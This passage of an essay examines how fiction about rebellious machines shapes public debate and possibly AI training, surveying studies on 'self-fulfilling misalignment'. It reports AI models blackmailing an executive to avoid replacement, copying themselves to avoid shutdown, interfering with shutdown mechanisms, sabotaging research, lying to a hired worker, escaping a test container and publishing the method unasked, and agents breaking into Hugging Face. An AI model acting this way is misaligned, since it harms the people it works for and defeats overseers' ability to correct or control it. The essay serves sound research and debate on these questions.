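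The reading fits Forster's story very well. The Committee forwards complaints and refuses to say whether there have been others. It is a familiar sort of office, and would work the same way if clerks did everything by hand. March-Russel, in *When the Machine Stops*, similarly reads the story as a comment on screen culture and on people's shrinking capacity to imagine and share an alternative. The reading fits *Colossus* less well, because the plot depends on a computer doing something no office could do.

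If Slocombe is right, the stories are poor evidence about future computers but may be better evidence about organisations, since Forster had seen offices and nobody in 1909 had seen a thinking machine. The difference may not matter much in practice. A government that runs its services through AI puts a machine inside an organisation that already behaved like one, so an observation about unaccountable offices could apply to both.

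### Gefter on ghost stories about chatbots

The science writer Amanda Gefter makes a similar argument about stories that people now tell as fact in *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026). In 2024 the historian Yuval Noah Harari told television audiences that OpenAI's model GPT-4, unable to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out robots, had hired a person through the site TaskRabbit and claimed to be visually impaired. Gefter checked the transcripts and found that researchers had told the model to hire someone and had given it an account, a false name and a credit card. They also dealt with the worker on its behalf and reminded it what it was doing when it lost track, though the model did invent the excuse about its eyesight.

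Gefter found much the same with Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI. In July 2025 he told a London audience that a chatbot facing replacement had copied itself to another server because it didn't want to be shut down. Gefter looked up a test by the group Apollo Research, in which researchers had instructed the model to promote renewable energy at all costs because nothing else mattered. They had also planted an email for it to read, which explained that the company was dropping that goal and how the model might copy itself. Hinton told Gefter he had relied on a paragraph in a report by Anthropic, so the transcripts she checked may not come from the test he meant.

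Gefter thinks people are more afraid of machines having desires than of machines being intelligent, and that the stories reveal more about people than about language models. She concludes that today's systems show no sign of having their own goals, and that the stories are "just stories or, more to the point, marketing copy". Polvinen (2026) quoted that line when recommending the essay.

She is right that the retellings left out the instructions, which changes what the tests mean. But a system that lies or copies itself to carry out an order is still a problem for whoever gave the order. WOPR also got its goal from its makers. Hinton replied to her with a version of instrumental convergence, arguing that an intelligent enough agent will work out for itself that it must survive to reach its goals.

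Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Gefter that this argument is very old and mistaken, since a person who goes to fetch a cup of coffee doesn't first try to gather all the world's resources. She credits the science fiction writer Ted Chiang with seeing that the picture comes from big corporations, which really do pursue one goal whatever the consequences. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that none of the leading defences of Hinton's idea establishes it in the strong form that the argument for human disempowerment needs. Mitchell's coffee example is less convincing. People fetch coffee sensibly because they care about many other things, and whether an AI system does too depends on how well its developers have trained it.

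Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* argues that HAL's fear of disconnection belongs to living things, which evolved to survive, and that people control the goals of properly designed AI from outside. A reader answered with a study in which some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism up to 97% of the time, despite an explicit instruction not to. The essay's author replied that the same models comply when the wording changes, which looks more like role-play than a drive to stay alive. That is a fair point about motive, but it would not reassure an engineer much, because no one can know in advance which wording the system will receive.

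Writers disagree about whether it matters if such a system really wants anything. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares say that whether a chess program "wants" to win depends on how you define the word. The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* objects that the answer affects what one should predict, and that much of their argument assumes a machine with intentions. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to be right about chess, at least, since the program plays the same moves whether or not we say it wants to win.

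The break-in at Hugging Face in July weakened Gefter's case more than any of these arguments did, because nobody had asked OpenAI's agents to attack that company. The incident doesn't show a will to survive, but it can't be explained by a storyteller leaving out the prompt. It also counts against the claim by Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, that people should see large models mainly as a way of using what others have written, like print or internet search, and not as agents. Their description fits a chatbot answering questions better than it fits OpenAI's agents.

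Still, people keep turning such incidents into better stories. In September 2026 the writer Isaac Marcet opened an essay in *El País* with an AI that had escaped from Anthropic's laboratory and was loose on the internet "like an eel". *Why was Claude Mythos thinking about Mark Fisher?* (González Senosiain, 2026) compares this with Anthropic's report. A simulated user had asked the model to try to get out of a secure container and send a message. It did both, but it showed no ability to reach its own weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. It also published details of its method on several obscure websites without being asked. Marcet's version is more dramatic, with an escape at a definite moment and a researcher interrupted while eating a sandwich, but the unrequested publishing should probably worry engineers more.

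### Whether extreme stories distort debate

In December 2018 the Royal Society published *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, based on four workshops with more than 150 experts. The report warned that exaggerated hopes and fears, and too much emphasis on human-like machines, could contribute to misinformed debate and so affect research, funding and regulation. The Society's summary, *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter*, published that year, asked why Western stories favour figures like the Terminator while Japanese ones more often show a friend, such as the cartoon cat Doraemon.

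The warning was a reasonable one about what might happen, but experiments by Hoes and Gilardi later found that headlines about catastrophe didn't reduce concern about present harms. People still make the charge. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) argues that talk of extinction distracts from lost jobs and environmental damage from data centres. It quotes Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, who calls such predictions "prophecies" because each depends on assumptions that nobody can test. Vermeer and his colleagues nevertheless wrote that they could not rule extinction out, and a confident denial would also depend on untestable assumptions.

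The biggest change since 2018 is in who tells the extreme stories. Two of the people behind the alarm of September 2026 were researchers. One had just left Anthropic, and the other still worked there and put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade above 10%. Philip Ball, in Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, says that the industry has profited from a long history of stories about intelligent machines. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* agrees that the percentages are guesswork but doubts that the warnings are marketing, since they invite politicians to halt the companies' data centres. Both can be right, because films may have made the public readier to listen to people who are sincere.

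Some insiders now write their forecasts as stories. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has an ending in which an AI system waits until its makers trust it, enriches the world, and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, finds this hard to take seriously. It does differ from *The Terminator* in useful ways. Readers can check its dates, since its authors named 2027 as the single most likely year when they published, though their median dates were somewhat later. Also, no hero saves humanity in that ending. But each added detail makes a story less likely, so the chance of that particular ending must be far lower than the one in five to one in three that its co-author Scott Alexander has given for human extinction by AI in general.

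Sounding like a film is no evidence against a claim either. In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, Bregman (2026) says that he dismissed the people with outlandish views for years, but now thinks they have predicted better than the critics who sounded sensible. A track record is a much better guide than tone, but correct predictions about how fast AI would improve don't establish that it will kill anyone.

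Sceptics can also cite past predictions of disaster that failed. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, overpopulation and other technological disasters that people expected to end civilisation, though it grants that each prediction needs judging on its own reasoning. That is necessary because past survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. As Bostrom points out, people can only look back on a history in which humanity survived, however dangerous that history was.

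### What would count as anticipation

Even if a story is not evidence about the future, its author may have understood something early. Admirers credit Forster with foreseeing the internet, artificial intelligence and the lockdowns of 2020, and Solove, in *A Century Ago, E.M. Forster's "The Machine Stops"*, finds many of today's problems in the story. Such claims need a stricter test, because they are easy to make afterwards, when a reader can pick out whatever came true.

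The work should describe a mechanism, or what leads to what. An example is "Crews who refuse unconfirmed orders will lose their jobs to a computer that obeys them", because an observer can look for each part of it. "Computers will become dangerous" doesn't include a mechanism.

A prediction should also be specific enough to have been wrong. A vague hit, even a striking one, is weak evidence, because many things could be described as people worshipping a machine. The misses count too, since a story with a hundred inventions will get a few right by luck. Forster's misses include a world served by giant air-ships and a single book of instructions for everybody.

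Finally, the story should say something that wasn't already commonplace when it was written. Vashti's video calls in *The Machine Stops* don't meet this standard, because *Punch* printed a cartoon of a couple talking to their distant daughter on a wall-sized screen in 1878, and the French novelist Albert Robida described a similar device in 1883. The fear of machine takeover was also familiar by the time of the Cold War films. In the 1940s, according to TechCentral.ie's *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, newspapers called the first electronic computers a controlled monster that might soon be "the monster in control". Jones published *Colossus* some twenty years later, so he can get credit only for his idea of how a takeover would happen.

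## The stories as text that AI models learn from

Developers train language models on text that includes novels, plot summaries, reviews and arguments about all of them. Some researchers suspect that a model that has learned from enough accounts of rebellious machines becomes more likely to act like one. They call this self-fulfilling misalignment, an idea that Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, set out in an essay in March 2025.

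### How a model learns what an AI is like

In pretraining, a model repeatedly predicts the next word of a text, and the training process adjusts its weights to improve its predictions. Much of the text consists of real or invented people talking, and knowing what a speaker is like makes their next sentence easier to predict. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) call a speaker's lasting traits, values and style a persona, and start from the hypothesis that pretraining teaches a model to imitate a great many personas.

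Developers then use post-training, with example conversations and feedback, to make the model play one character, a helpful AI assistant. If the hypothesis is right, this character is a mixture of ones the model has already learned. Post-training covers only some situations, and in others the model may fall back on what AIs usually do in its training text. AIs in that text often fight back when people try to switch them off, as HAL 9000 does. This could happen even if the model doesn't believe the stories and isn't afraid of anything.

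Fiction makes up a fair amount of that text. According to *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026), the journalist Alex Reisner found that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's model LLaMA were fiction. But most novels contain no AI, and books are only one part of the training text, so this figure doesn't show how often rebellious machines appear in it.

### Adding and removing text about AI

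In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by training small models from scratch and changing only the text about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and learned from 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One model received ordinary web text. Another received the same text with most mentions of AI filtered out. For the other two, the researchers added artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced a difficult choice and behaved badly (for one model) or well (for the other). The documents included research papers, news articles, textbook chapters, science fiction passages and film summaries.

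The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and gave it 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The added documents covered the 2,671 scenarios taken from articles but not the 1,503 taken from textbooks, so that the researchers could test whether the effect carried over. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

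| Training text | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios | Article scenarios after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| AI text filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Documents about bad AIs added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Documents about good AIs added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Choosing at random would score 50%, so the documents about bad AIs only moved the model from slightly better than chance to chance. They made no difference on the textbook scenarios, and after post-training this model behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. But when the researchers added such documents only in the last 1% of training, the model chose the bad action 74% of the time, and 43% after post-training. Text about bad AIs can therefore do harm, at least in small models that have just learned from it. The benefit of documents about good AIs was larger and more consistent.

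The test asks a model to pick a letter. It can't show what a more capable system would do with a company's email account.

### Blackmail to avoid replacement

Anthropic had run a test of that kind in 2025, putting 16 models from several developers in invented situations where they could reach their goals only by doing something unethical (Fortune, 2025). In one, an AI agent whose goal is to serve American interests learns from a company's email that an executive is going to wipe the agent and is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair. Anthropic stressed that it had designed the scenarios to force such a choice, so the results don't show how often models would do this in ordinary use.

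In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's own model, Claude, had done it. They considered whether post-training had accidentally rewarded such conduct, but concluded that it had mostly failed to cover such situations. Nearly all of Claude's safety training consisted of chats, with no examples of an AI using tools such as email on its own. In their account, the model treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as such stories usually go. In a related test that supports this, the model sabotaged a cancer research project more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Post-training had apparently improved the character called Claude more than the model's general idea of an AI.

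Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely" learned the idea from science fiction, but they did not train a model without science fiction to check. In a public statement quoted in Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), Anthropic blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", a broader category that could include news, forum posts and safety research.

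To test a remedy, the researchers trained a model further on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's account of how Claude should think and behave, and on stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a separate comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents cut the rates of blackmail and similar misconduct by a factor of between 1.3 and 3. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. They also explained the AI's reasons for its choices and showed how it kept its composure.

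This is good evidence that stories can change what a model does. It is weaker evidence that older stories caused the blackmail, because a remedy can work regardless of what caused the problem.

The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the test. Haiku 4.5's score means little, because Anthropic had trained it on scenarios very similar to the test. Opus 4.5 never had that training, so its zero is more convincing. The Next Web also points out that Kyle wouldn't care whether the letter came from a wish to survive or from an imitation of one. The difference should matter to an engineer, because training on better stories might cure an imitation but do much less about a system that has worked out for itself that it can't reach its goal once it is switched off.

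### OpenAI's larger trial

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a March 2026 OpenAI report, Tomek Korbak and colleagues tried the documents of Tice and colleagues on a larger model, about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. After ordinary pretraining, one copy was trained on 230,000 documents about good AIs, another on the same number about bad AIs, and a third on neither. All three were then trained in mathematics, coding and reasoning. The researchers left out safety training so that it wouldn't hide the effect of the documents.

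On the multiple-choice scenarios, the copies ranked as expected, with smaller gaps than in the original study. The pattern mostly disappeared in more realistic tests. The copies trained on text about good AIs and text about bad AIs scored about the same on most of the chat tests, which included conversations chosen because models tended to deceive in them. On task-based tests, such as coding problems that the models could pass only by cheating, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

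On one test of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on text about bad AIs did better than the copy trained on text about good ones. Both did at least as well as the untreated copy on every chat test. OpenAI suggests that training on text about misconduct of either kind may have made the subject more prominent for the model and so made good conduct easier to learn. If so, stories about dangerous machines could sometimes help, though this is only a guess.

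### Why the three results differ

OpenAI's trial agrees with Anthropic's on the one test they share, though their other results seem to conflict. On an adapted version of the blackmail scenario, the copy of OpenAI's model trained on text about good AIs behaved better than the copy trained on text about bad ones. Much of the remaining disagreement probably comes from how closely each test resembled the added text, and from the training that followed.

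Tice and colleagues tested their models on scenarios very close to the documents, or at least in the same multiple-choice form, and found the largest effects. OpenAI found that the effects faded as the tests became less like the documents. Anthropic's blackmail test was also far from its stories, but its documents described the character the model would later play and explained that character's choices. The documents OpenAI borrowed, by contrast, described many different AIs in invented situations.

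Later training differed even more. Tice and colleagues used fairly standard post-training, which narrowed but did not close the gap between their models. Anthropic's improvement survived reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a good score. But those tasks were meant to make the model harmless, so they trained it in the same direction as the documents. OpenAI's tasks rewarded correct answers in mathematics and code, and did not reward the model for keeping whatever it had learned about being a good AI.

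### How fragile the effect is

A larger set of experiments supports this explanation. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) used models of up to 110 billion parameters and an invented world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading runs. Some models first learned from 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow a fair-minded charter. The researchers then trained them on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the cheapest price led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, a model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the cheapest crew cut this to 13%. The model still praised the charter when asked about it, so its answers did not reliably predict its choices.

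Giving a model good values earlier in training may help. Minder and colleagues added short reflections on the desired values to about a tenth of the pretraining documents. Models that received these from the start followed the values more faithfully, and chose better in unfamiliar moral dilemmas, than models that received them only near the end. On dilemmas involving AI risk, the advantage was about 4 percentage points for their smaller models and 19 for their larger ones. Tice and colleagues, by contrast, got most of the benefit from text added late. Both studies used small models, and neither included the long reinforcement learning that leading developers now use.

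A story's characters, as well as its plot, seem to affect what a model learns from it. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes training OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people, with no AIs in them. In 100 of the stories, a helpful character starts giving subtly harmful advice after an insult. The trained model did the same in 16% of conversations in which the user became rude, and never when the user stayed polite. In other experiments, models took on the habits of helpful characters more readily than those of dismissive ones, apparently because the helpful characters were more like the assistant.

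On that evidence, HAL might be a worse influence than Skynet, because HAL is courteous, competent and eager to help before it starts killing the crew, while Skynet hardly speaks and doesn't help anyone. The finding also implies that removing every story about AI would leave many human characters whose bad habits a model could pick up. But the stories tested were short and artificial, and were fed to a finished model in a concentrated dose. Nobody has shown that a novel scattered among hundreds of billions of words has the same effect.

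### What no experiment has isolated

No study has measured the influence of *The Machine Stops*, *R.U.R.*, *Colossus* or any other particular work. The nearest attempt is the filtered model of Tice and colleagues. Their blocklist removed any document that mentioned HAL 9000 or Skynet, but also any that mentioned OpenAI, Anthropic or large language models, and many that used a word like "robot" near a word like "dangerous". It removed more than 9% of the pretraining text, including an article about ethics in the US Defense Department. The fall from 45% to 31% therefore resulted from removing all of this text together, and fiction's share of the effect could be large or close to zero.

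One group of researchers rewrote out-of-copyright novels to include a kind AI, giving Huckleberry Finn a cheerful and loyal AI companion. Training on these stories worked much less well than training on documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. The researchers suspect that a novel spends too many words on scenery and other characters. Anthropic's stories, which were more successful, focused on the AI and its reasons for acting. A film summary that consists mostly of Skynet's attack may therefore teach a model more about AI than a whole novel does, though nobody has tested this.

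In *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) had a Google model recall the decisions that machines make in 824 works, including *R.U.R.*, *2001* and *The Terminator*. It got Skynet's motive wrong, describing it as preserving life on the planet. The fictional machines did what human judges wanted 21.2% of the time. When the model faced the same dilemmas, its choices agreed with the judges 79.4% of the time, and 95.8% with a written list of rules. With no rules and a prompt designed to mislead it, agreement fell to 23.3%. The model had evidently learned the stories without imitating the villains, but a misleading prompt could make it behave about as badly as they did.

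### Different stories

Ed Finn, who directs a centre for science and the imagination at Arizona State University, wants people to write better stories for AI models to learn from. In *Better Bedtime Stories for AI*, Finn (2026) compares developers to parents who tell their toddlers about every bad decision in history and hardly ever about a good one. He calls the text a model learns from its "imagination diet" and names the *Terminator* films, *2001* and *Westworld* among the bad influences. He thinks models need stories in which robots behave well, and that removing the worst text isn't enough. Some people are already writing such stories, and Tice and colleagues thank a group called Hyperstition for hundreds of thousands of them.

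The experiments give Finn's proposal some support, since adding good examples had a much larger effect than removing bad ones. But in many of the documents that Tice and colleagues used, an AI considers the harmful choice, sees its appeal and turns it down, so the examples that worked best weren't cheerful. Writers would also have to decide what counts as behaving well. Susan Calvin thinks Asimov's Machines behave admirably, yet they take over the world economy and mislead everyone about it. A collection of stories about kind and competent AIs could easily include many about machine guardianship.

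Some people conclude instead that writers should stop publishing warnings that models might learn from. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, rejects this in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*. It argues that one more story adds very little to the thousands that already exist, and that getting people to think about the future of AI does much more good than the story could do harm. If experiments prove the group wrong, it says, companies should clean their training data, because nobody could organise the whole world to stop discussing the subject.

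The drop-in-the-ocean argument applies only to the next story, so it doesn't show that the thousands already written are harmless together. The argument about who should act is stronger. A developer can leave a story out of the training text, label it or outweigh it with other documents, and people can still read it. If its author had withheld it, readers would have lost the warning, and the model would still have learned from the rest of the internet. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* quotes Turner himself calling self-fulfilling misalignment "pretty hypothetical". That still seems fair for the largest models, and a hypothetical risk would be a poor reason to give up stories like *WarGames*, which prompted a president to ask a useful question.
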